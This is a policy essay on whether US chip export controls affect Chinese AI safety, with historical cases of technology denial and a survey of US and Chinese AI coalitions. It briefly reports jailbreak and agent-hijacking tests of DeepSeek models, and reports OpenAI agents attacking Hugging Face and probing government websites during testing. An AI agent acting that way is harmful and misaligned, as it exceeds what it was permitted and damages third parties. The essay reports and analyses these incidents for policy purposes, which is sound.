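In the 2025 talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, divided Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The authorities still focus more on information security and keeping politically sensitive topics out of AI answers than on catastrophic misuse or AI that escapes human control, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of conversations around China's main AI conference. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements.

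Chinese institutions do more about these dangers through voluntary schemes. In February 2025 several launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The country's main AI standards body has since set up a working group on AI safety. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed testing institution, has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT invites companies to register for its assessments, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports, so a developer with a weak model can presumably stay away.

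A major state-affiliated think tank has accepted that very advanced AI might escape human control, but it ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* adds that the same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Companies have also made promises, with mixed results. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Chinese developers signed safety commitments through CAICT and renewed them in 2025 without DeepSeek. Some had also signed the international commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. None of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those by 2025, though compliance was patchy in other countries too. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab went further than most, working with Concordia AI on a framework for managing severe risks and publishing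 results from its own evaluations.

According to the Asia Society, leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Chinese law mostly requires control over content, so a laboratory that does only what the law requires will do little about bioweapons or loss of control, however many chips it has.

### What outside testers found

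In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. In one part of the study, the testers made harmful requests using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's models gave detailed help in 95 to 100 per cent of the tests and the American models in 5 to 12 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read.

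The method may have widened the gap. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, so it did not test any filters that DeepSeek adds to its service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 cannot be downloaded, so CAISI must have used them through their makers' services, with those services' filters in place. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls. But researchers outside government reached a similar result. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts.

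Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did somewhat better. CAISI judged the model potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, though GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison, and its safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks. Zhipu works under the same chip controls as its Chinese competitors and has delayed releases because it was short of computing power. If its safeguards really are better, a shortage of chips cannot fully explain why its competitors' safeguards are worse.

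Preventing misuse is also only part of safety. Concordia AI, which runs its own tests of frontier models, reports in *AI Safety in China* (2026) that in the first quarter of 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

### How could the controls have made Chinese AI less safe?

Several people told the Asia Society's researchers that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for testing and evaluation. This is the most direct claim that the controls have harmed safety, but the people making it had something to gain. Export controls and the Entity List had become the main Chinese grievance, and removing companies from the list was the goodwill gesture they most often requested from Washington.

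DeepSeek's own figures for V3 also make it hard to blame weak refusals on a lack of chips. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests during its final tuning, which took 5,000 of V3's 2,788,000 chip-hours. Ten times as much tuning would have added 1.6 per cent to the total. A chip shortage is more likely to hinder testing for loss of control, which can take far more computing power because testers may need to put a capable agent through long tasks many times.

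Haste is another possible cause, since Chinese laboratories tend to release new models quickly. The controls may have added to the pressure to hurry by putting them further behind, but most would have been trying to catch up anyway because they had far less money than their American rivals. A lack of chips can also delay releases, but a delay does little for safety if the laboratory has no chips to run tests on.

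Open release weakens safeguards whatever the developer's intentions. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, and CAISI warns that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Chinese open models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads last year on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A company without enough chips has an extra reason to publish its models, because its users then supply the computing power. But any company behind its rivals can use open release to win customers, and Meta published its Llama models without being short of chips. An open model is also not necessarily easy to jailbreak, since the American group in CAISI's test included the open-weight gpt-oss.

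Denial might also cut Chinese researchers off from foreign colleagues who know more about safety. Some contact has survived. Chinese companies made their promises in Seoul well after October 2022, and Shanghai AI Lab based its evaluations on methods used around the world. Putting a company on the Entity List could still discourage foreigners from working with it, but these examples don't show how often that happens.

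None of these tests or interviews isolates the effect of the controls. A better study would compare spending on testing at similar laboratories with different access to chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 could allow such a comparison, because some companies will lose far more rented computing power than others. For now, the evidence links weak Chinese safeguards more closely to regulators' demands and the companies' commercial position than to the controls.

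### How much time does a lead buy?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the best-known case that denial helps safety. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make AI safe, and that export controls create the necessary margin. If the two countries were level, he argued, neither could wait without falling behind.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress. He argued that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which could soon make it improve faster than people could learn to control it. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. With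 today's models, he argued, "even an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

The American lead limits how far companies could slow down if China did not. Amodei argues that if they gave up more than their lead, Chinese projects could overtake them and create a serious national security risk. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he therefore wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Sullivan used almost exactly the same phrase in 2022. Amodei recommends stricter controls on chips and chipmaking tools, and thinks these and other measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but it would also bear some of the burden of slowing down.

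The lead is currently too short for the plan. If American developers are eight months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese developers carry on as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 16 months. The Americans make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain eight months for safety research. The gain equals the original lead at any reduced pace, so it falls short of Amodei's extra year. If they spent a quarter of their lead, as in his 2025 example, they would gain only two months.

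ChinaTalk is more optimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from if those models came out more slowly. If Chinese developers slowed to three quarters of their previous pace in the example above, the lead would last 32 months and American developers would gain 16 months for safety. That fraction is invented, but the reasoning is plausible. ChinaTalk also considers a case where American companies hold back finished models for another six months of testing. Chinese developers might lose about six months of material to copy, in which case the gap would hardly change.

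Moving computing power to safety research would also set an American laboratory back less than it seems. Each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.25 months of progress, so a laboratory that gave half of its computing power to safety would lose about that much of its lead. The controls have probably made this loss easier to accept by lengthening the lead.

### Why racing leaves less time for safety research

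A government that denies chips to a rival may also hurry its own developers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that faster development would leave less time for safety research at every level of capability. For example, if a race led a laboratory to replace its best model every three months instead of every six, safety researchers would have half as long to study each model before a more dangerous one arrived.

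Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs advanced models, so slower development would slow the research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that researchers learn more from better models, but they compare how much time researchers have at the same level of capability. A laboratory could make up for lost time by hiring twice as many safety researchers, if the work can be divided that way. They expect laboratories to put people and AI systems to work on improving capability instead, because competition encourages it.

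Racing also makes testing for danger less useful. Finding that a model is unsafe helps only if the developer is willing to hold it back. Many other safety methods depend on the same willingness, because they work only up to a certain level of capability.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice with a simple game between two countries. Each gets 3 if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, rather than the 2 that supporters of racing might expect, because of the added dangers. Only the ranking of these payoffs matters. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, because 1 is more than 0. The case against racing therefore depends on influencing the rival's choice, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country can do through cooperation and deterrence.

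Their objection applies only partly to denial. They define a race as a policy with two priorities, which are to avoid any restraint on one's own developers and to slow the competitor. Chip controls serve only the second. A government could deny chips to China and still require its own companies to wait, which is what Amodei wants. Successful controls should make waiting easier, because the rival would be further behind.

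### What American companies did with their lead

Anthropic delayed the release of its first Claude model by roughly six months, partly to avoid setting off a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei says the delay probably had real commercial consequences. So a leading company did once spend time on caution, but it lost ground to an American competitor, which controls on China could not have prevented.

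Anthropic later pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The change supports Amodei's view that a company needs a lead before it can stop. But Anthropic's nearest competitors are American, so an eight-month lead over China does not allow it to pause if OpenAI is only weeks behind.

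Companies did pause later that year, after accidents. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to stop training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, after its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. None of the pauses came close to the extra year that Amodei thinks researchers need, and two weeks is only about 6 per cent of an eight-month lead. The pauses show that leading companies will stop briefly when something goes wrong, but they don't show that the lead over China persuaded them to.

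Many employees at frontier AI companies think the companies cannot slow down much further on their own. In July 2026, 1,224 of them asked the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development. Their letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and each country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". By November Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, had proposed a law limiting how fast AI may improve itself. He still wanted to maintain export controls, and he still rejected a complete pause because it might allow authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

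Export controls have also delayed American models directly. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with the controls, according to Fortune (2026). Such a delay helps safety only if the company uses it for more testing.

### Does denial encourage deregulation?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that politicians and companies use the race with China as a reason to give up safety rules. In 2025, for example, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned Congress that the United States would lose to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it did not become law. Abiri thinks giving up safety rules is pointless because any lead soon disappears, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. But percentages are a poor measure of the gap, which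 has been fairly steady when measured in months. Abiri's evidence that leads disappear is less convincing than his examples of the political argument.

President Trump has used that argument. He rejected Amodei's proposal in September 2026, and CBS News quoted him as saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as adding that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". This counts against the claim that a lead improves safety, because Trump believed that the United States had a lead and still refused to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, any leader that thinks the risk is low does the same.

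His administration has not rejected every precaution. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with leading companies, includes steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators. A June 2026 executive order also began a classified process for testing AI's cyber abilities. But participation is voluntary, and no single American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China's authorities also lack the capacity to evaluate frontier models. A chip shortage cannot be the main reason for this weakness, since the United States has the same weakness.

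The chip controls are not closely linked to deregulation. The Biden administration tightened them while setting up an American AI safety institute. Trump has opposed safety rules but has been more willing to sell China advanced chips such as the H200. Officials can defend both denial and deregulation as ways to win a race, but they can adopt one without the other.

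## What did states do when they were shut out of earlier technologies?

Britain tested an atomic bomb six years after the United States stopped sharing nuclear information with it. China tested one five years after the Soviet Union began to withdraw its help. Critics of the chip controls can cite both as cases where denial failed, and supporters can cite the Soviet computer industry, which fell far behind under a Western embargo. The table compares five of the best-known cases.

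| Excluded state | What it lost | Its own version | Time taken | Access later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946 | American nuclear information | Atomic bomb, October 1952 | 6 years | Yes, from 1958 |
| China, 1959–60 | Soviet bomb design and advisers | Atomic bomb, October 1964 | 5 years | Civil nuclear technology from Russia in the 1990s |
| Soviet Union, from about 1950 | Western computers and chipmaking tools | Copies of IBM's System/360, about 1972 | 7 years behind IBM | Yes, from about 1990 |
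| India, 1980s | The Cray supercomputer it wanted | PARAM 8000, 1991 | 3 years from the start of the project | Gradually, from the 1990s |
| China, 2015 | Intel chips for supercomputers | Sunway TaihuLight, June 2016 | 14 months | No, the restrictions grew |

### Two atomic bombs

British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information even with close allies. British scientists still in the United States could no longer see papers they had written days earlier.

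The Act does little to explain why Britain wanted a bomb. Ministers had approved a plutonium plant in December 1945, and the military chiefs had recommended acquiring nuclear weapons in July 1946. Churchill told Parliament in November 1945 that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him, according to the UK government's *What's the Context?* (2022). Clement Attlee's government formally decided to build one in January 1947, knowing that it could not afford the programme. It worried about the Soviet Union and could not yet count on American protection. It also wanted prestige, and Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, said that "we've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Britain would probably have built the bomb with American help if that had been available, but denial meant it had to build one alone.

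American officials knew that Britain was the next most likely country to build a bomb because its scientists were returning from the Manhattan Project. The United States could withhold new information, but Britain already had much of the earlier information and kept a share of the uranium that the two countries were buying together.

The cost of Britain's bomb is hard to establish. Churchill told the House of Commons in 1952 that "well over £100 million" had been spent on it without Parliament's knowledge, according to History Today's *First British Atomic Bomb Test*. Hansard (1956), the parliamentary record, records a minister's refusal to say how much the government spent on nuclear weapons between 1951 and 1955. At the 1952 exchange rate, £100 million was about $280 million, compared with roughly $2 billion for the Manhattan Project. Even if the true figure was twice as high, Britain saved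 a great deal by knowing which methods worked.

UK Defence Journal quotes the engineer Leonard Owen praising the McMahon Act after Britain's first atomic test, much as Huawei's Xu Zhijun later thanked the United States for its chip controls. But the United States tested a hydrogen bomb only a month after that test, and Britain didn't test its own until 1957. Congress relaxed the Act in 1958. Britain's success probably helped persuade the Americans, though they had also become more eager for scientific help from allies after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957.

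By then Britain needed less from the Americans. A British participant interviewed in WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information* recalled that Britain no longer wanted help with enriching uranium, because it had built its own plant, but that a submarine reactor design was very valuable. Britain also didn't try to stay independent in everything. According to the UK government's *The History of the UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, it cancelled its own Blue Streak missile in 1960 and later bought American Polaris and then Trident missiles. Britain went back to its old supplier when it could, whereas Beijing has kept steering firms towards domestic chips since Washington reopened sales of the H200.

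China also started its bomb programme before it lost foreign help. Mao Zedong's government decided to pursue nuclear weapons in 1955, and in 1957 the Soviet Union promised it a sample bomb. Moscow withdrew that promise in June 1959 and called its advisers home in the summer of 1960. By then Soviet engineers had designed and equipped much of the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Chinese engineers finished it and had enough enriched uranium for a test in 1964. The government kept paying for the work through the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people.

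Counting only the five years from cut-off to test overstates what China did alone, because it leaves out the Soviet help China had already received. The five years also don't show that the cut-off made China faster. China might well have had its uranium sooner if the Soviet engineers had stayed at Lanzhou.

### Three attempts to replace foreign computers

The United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which lasted until 1994. Soviet engineers had a working computer of their own by the end of 1950, and in the late 1960s their best machine, the BESM-6, could do about a million operations a second. But Soviet factories made many incompatible models, so programmers had to keep rewriting the same software.

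At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, mainly so that Soviet computers could run programs written for IBM's machines. IBM had begun delivering the System/360 in 1965. The Soviet bloc started making its copies around 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Copying saved a lot of work on software, but it meant that Soviet engineers started each new design only after the original had gone on sale.

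The embargo was only one cause of the lag. Soviet planners rewarded factories for meeting output targets, and customers could not switch to a better manufacturer. Spies and front companies also got some Western machines past the embargo. When the controls loosened around 1990, imported personal computers quickly displaced Soviet ones, so four decades of protection from Western competition had not made the industry competitive. Nobody knows how the industry would have done under the same planners with access to Western tools.

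In India a refusal led more directly to a new programme. In the 1980s the government asked to buy a powerful Cray supercomputer, but the United States was worried about nuclear weapons research and would sell it only a weaker model for weather forecasting. India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in 1988 to build an alternative, and the centre introduced its PARAM 8000 supercomputer in 1991. Its budget for the first three years is usually given as 300 to 375 million rupees, somewhat over $20 million at the time.

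The PARAM 8000 ran many small processors in parallel. These were transputers made by a British company, Inmos, and India could buy them freely. Washington had denied India a finished machine but not the parts to build one. Indian engineers gained useful skills in connecting and programming processors, but the centre still relies mostly on foreign ones. One of its recent AI systems uses Nvidia's A100.

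China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer is the case closest to today's controls. In 2015 the United States refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade of China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Fourteen months later TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors, took first place. It ran at 93 petaflops (93 million billion calculations per second), almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2. The project cost about 1.8 billion yuan ($270 million).

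TaihuLight was well under way before the ban, because designing a processor and building a supercomputer around it takes longer than 14 months, and an earlier Sunway machine had already run on Chinese processors in 2011. TaihuLight was also weak at moving data. On a test that depends heavily on memory, it reached less than half a per cent of its maximum speed.

The ban probably delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade by two or three years and led China to develop an accelerator it might not have developed otherwise. The operators had planned to finish the upgrade around 2015, but they had to replace Intel's accelerators with a Chinese design. The upgraded machine entered the world ranking in June 2018 with 61 petaflops. Washington later added more Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List, in 2019 and 2021.

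### Why controls on centrifuges became weaker

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. A gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. Each machine separates only a little, so engineers connect many in a chain.

During the Second World War, the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed 12,000 people at its peak. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year, according to the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). He thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

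American officials had anticipated this. In 1954 the US occupation authorities in Germany rejected a Brazilian request to buy centrifuges from a German firm, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. A 1960 memo in the Wilson Center's archive warned that centrifuges could enable 20 to 30 more countries to enrich uranium.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that almost any state could now build a basic one without foreign help or restricted materials. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very limited staff and technical resources. He attributes this to countries' engineering abilities improving while the technology stood still. Export controls had been a real obstacle but stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s.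 He therefore recommends putting more effort into reducing states' motives for wanting nuclear weapons.

Other researchers put more weight on foreign supplies. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on smuggling and export controls, argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

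These accounts can be reconciled. A state that could eventually have built a centrifuge might still prefer to buy one, and blocking the purchase would then delay the state but not stop it for good. But some states seem to have needed more help than Kemp's conclusion implies. Libya bought centrifuge parts and designs from Pakistani-led smugglers but never enriched any uranium with them before it gave up the effort in 2003. Iran began its secret work in the mid-1980s and took about two decades to get a chain of centrifuges running.

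Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 1960 memo might have led readers to fear. Many states that could enrich uranium have not wanted a bomb, or not enough to accept the consequences. This partly supports Kemp's emphasis on motives. It also makes the small number of nuclear powers poor evidence that export controls worked.

### When China cut off rare earths

China has also denied supplies to other countries. In 2009 it mined almost all of the world's rare earths, metals that it restricted again in 2025. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72 per cent, lowering the full-year limit by 40 per cent to about 30,000 tonnes. That September, during a dispute over the Senkaku Islands, it halted shipments to Japan. Prices of individual metals rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level. China lifted the quotas in 2015 after losing a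 case at the World Trade Organization.

Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, measured how foreign manufacturers responded to this episode. They scored how hard each rare earth is to replace, from 0 to 100, and multiplied that score by how much of the metal each industry uses, directly or through its suppliers. The sum across all rare earths is the industry's exposure. Using data on the 50 largest economies from 2002 to 2018, they compared more exposed industries with less exposed ones in the same country or region, before and after 2010. They used a language model to identify patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them.

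Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 7.4 per cent more of these patents after the restrictions. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or about 3 per cent in total by 2018. The effect on exports was nearly twice as large in Japan, but too small in the United States to distinguish from zero. Chinese industries showed no significant change in patents or exports, even though they had cheaper access to the metals.

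The economists explain the result by how hard rare earths are to replace. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, ε. If the price of an input rises by a factor of P and technology stays the same, spending on it relative to other inputs changes by a factor of:

P^(1 − ε)

When ε is below 1, a higher price makes companies spend relatively more on the input, so an invention that saves some of it becomes more valuable. General Motors, for example, patented a way to coat magnet powder that needed less of the rare earth dysprosium. When ε is above 1, companies switch to other inputs and have less reason to invent. In slides for a talk on the study, Alfaro and colleagues (2026) estimate ε at 0.77 for transport equipment and 1.39 for textiles. A tenfold price rise would therefore increase relative spending on rare earths by about 70 per cent in transport equipment and reduce it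 by about 60 per cent in textiles.

The study is one of the few in this field with a comparison group, and exposed and less exposed industries had followed similar paths before 2010. But it is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it measures only the difference between industries. More exposed industries could do better than others even while whole economies lost from the restrictions. In the economists' own model, new technology offset most of the harm, but other countries still lost slightly and China gained slightly.

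Manufacturers became better at using rare earths much faster than other countries became able to supply them. California's Mountain Pass mine reopened but soon shut again when its owner went bankrupt. A processing plant in Malaysia started work in 2013, but China still refined more than 91 per cent of the world's supply in 2024, according to *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025). The burst of patents faded after China lifted its quotas. In Chinese AI, too, efficiency has so far improved faster than chipmaking. Within a couple of years, DeepSeek reduced the computing power its models needed, while SMIC is still well behind TSMC.

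In their slides, Alfaro and colleagues use American limits on AI chips as an example of sanctions that may backfire. In an article for general readers, *When supply shocks to essential inputs spur innovation*, they cite warnings from executives at Nvidia, which stood to gain from selling chips.

The parallel between rare earths and computing power is weaker than they suggest, for two reasons. First, rare earths are a tiny part of most manufacturers' costs, while computing power is one of the largest costs of developing AI. The slides put rare earths at about 41 cents for every $1,000 of vehicle parts, so even a tenfold price rise would add less than $4. Second, AI researchers use computing power to make discoveries. A carmaker doesn't need many rare earths to design a motor that uses fewer of them, but an AI laboratory has to run experiments on chips to find out how to use fewer chips.

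### The programmes that few people remember

Histories of technology denial tend to cover the countries that succeeded in developing their own replacements, because a bomb test or a record-breaking supercomputer makes headlines, while a programme that runs out of money may leave only a file in an archive. Suppose 20 countries lose access to a technology and try to replace it, and six succeed. If historians write about all six successes but only four of the failures, 60% of the recorded cases will be successes, twice the true rate of 30%. Neither figure includes countries that decided not to try.

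Some states that were shut out failed or gave up, unlike China with TaihuLight. East Germany, which was also under the CoCom embargo, spent heavily on microelectronics. In September 1988 its engineers presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a one-megabit memory chip, a type Japanese companies were already mass-producing. East Germany still had not produced the chip in large numbers when it ceased to exist two years later. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile in the early 1990s after Western governments restricted missile technology and pressed it to stop. In 1976 South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, under American pressure that went beyond export controls.

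Selection can also bias the evidence because governments usually deny technology to countries that look capable of using it, as the United States did with Britain. These countries would succeed more often than average even without denial, so their success is weak evidence that denial helped them. The same problem arises with Chinese companies on the Entity List.

Kemp's sample of twenty countries is broader than the usual cases, but it includes only countries that have worked on centrifuges, so it leaves out any that the controls discouraged from starting. The rare-earth study largely avoids this problem because it includes industries whether or not they found a way to use smaller amounts of rare earths.

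### Why denial held in some cases and failed in others

Denial worked least well where the excluded country could still get most of what it needed. India had British transputer chips, Britain had its returning scientists, and China in 2015 could still buy foreign chipmaking tools and design software. The Soviet Union had to replace many more tools, materials and components. China has faced a similar task since the American rules of October 2022, so another country's success in replacing one finished product is weak evidence that China will succeed.

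The number of suppliers also matters. Washington alone could not stop India from buying British processors, and smugglers could look for centrifuge parts in many countries. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so a few governments can keep them from China. But a near-monopoly in rare earths did not prevent foreign companies from using less of them. Having few suppliers makes an input harder to obtain or reproduce, and does less to stop buyers from economising on it.

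A country also has a better chance of catching up when the technology it wants stays the same. An atomic bomb built to a 1945 design was still a formidable weapon in 1964, and a 1960s centrifuge can still enrich uranium for a bomb today. A computer becomes outdated much faster. If performance doubles every two years, a country seven years behind has machines about one eleventh as powerful as the best.

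With chips, as with Soviet computers, all three conditions favour the side imposing the controls. But we can't tell how much each one contributed in the Soviet case, because they occurred together and alongside central planning. China also differs from the Soviet Union in having competitive private companies and a huge electronics industry that sells worldwide. The value of a lasting lead also depends on what the AI is for. If some dangerous or decisive use requires only a fixed level of ability, a country can reach that level years late and still gain the capability, as China did with the bomb in 1964.

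## How has China responded to allied AI blocs and closed models since 2025?

China has responded to American AI alliances and closed models mainly with diplomacy. It has founded its own AI organisation, warned of countermeasures and agreed to regular talks with Washington. There is little sign so far that the alliances or closed models made its developers work faster.

These events are the closest thing so far to a test of an exclusive consortium, a group of allied states that jointly develops or controls frontier AI and keeps rivals out. They are a poor test because the American-led bloc does not develop AI, and because when Washington restricted the most capable American models in June 2026, it kept them from its allies as well as from China.

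### How exclusive is Pax Silica?

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make AI supply chains, from mineral refining through chipmaking to data centres, less dependent on China. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists seven first signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Other accounts add the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. By August 2026 Pax Silica had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate and vaguer AI Opportunity Statement.

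Members have promised very little. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes a non-binding declaration that created no new policies or agreements. Christopher Cytera, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, says the criteria for joining are unclear and the commitments vague. He also quotes Pablo Chavez of CNAS, who described a contradiction in American policy as "[d]iscipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington". Washington wanted its partners to coordinate their export controls, but it had decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee.

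The US Congress does not seem to rely on Pax Silica to bind allies either. The Korea Times reports that senators have added the Match Act to a defence bill. The act would require allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to follow American restrictions on chipmaking equipment more closely. Both countries are already in Pax Silica, so membership alone has evidently not made them do so.

The coalition became somewhat firmer on 15 November 2026, when ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed to define sensitive technologies as including software and knowledge as well as goods, reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their own controls, and proposed five working groups. The Netherlands, the only source of EUV machines, did not sign.

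Pax Silica therefore took away almost nothing that China had not already lost to earlier controls. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* finds it less focused on restricting access to frontier AI than the Biden administration's policies were. Chinese officials had reason to worry about what the group might become, but unlike after the chip rules of October 2022, they had no sudden loss to make up for. If Beijing reacted mildly to Pax Silica, that is weak evidence of how it would react to a consortium that pooled its members' chips and laboratories.

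### China's own organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders around 1 November. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, calls WAICO China's answer to Pax Silica in Ng and Chan's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. But Pax Silica, the American bloc, was formed six weeks after Xi promoted WAICO, so it cannot be the origin of the idea. The chip controls were much older and may have contributed to it. Pax Silica may also have given Beijing a reason to hurry and other governments a reason to pay attention.

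Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement of China's AI alliance in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. A month later the number had risen to 38, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement in November.

A draft State Department letter suggests that some American officials wanted countries to choose between the American and Chinese AI coalitions. The letter, which Reuters reported on in August (Jerusalem Post, 2026), was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Officials wrote that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries would have to leave the American coalition if they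 joined the Chinese one. The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether it would change the text first, so the letter is not evidence of a settled policy.

Kazakhstan was the only country that Reuters knew to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It entered Pax Silica in June, bringing large reserves of critical minerals, and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, then went to Shanghai and praised China's leadership. He risked little, because the main benefit Reuters lists for Pax Silica members is access to shared investment projects.

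Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa among the founders. Of the 29, only Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica. The two groups compete little for the same members, because China mostly recruited countries that the United States had not. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system.

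WAICO can help Chinese companies find users abroad and win support for Beijing when governments negotiate AI rules. It does much less to help Chinese developers who are short of chips build frontier AI, because no founding member except China makes advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory or lithography machines. Malaysia and Indonesia host data centres where Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips, but Washington decides who may use those chips.

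### The models that Anthropic and Washington withheld

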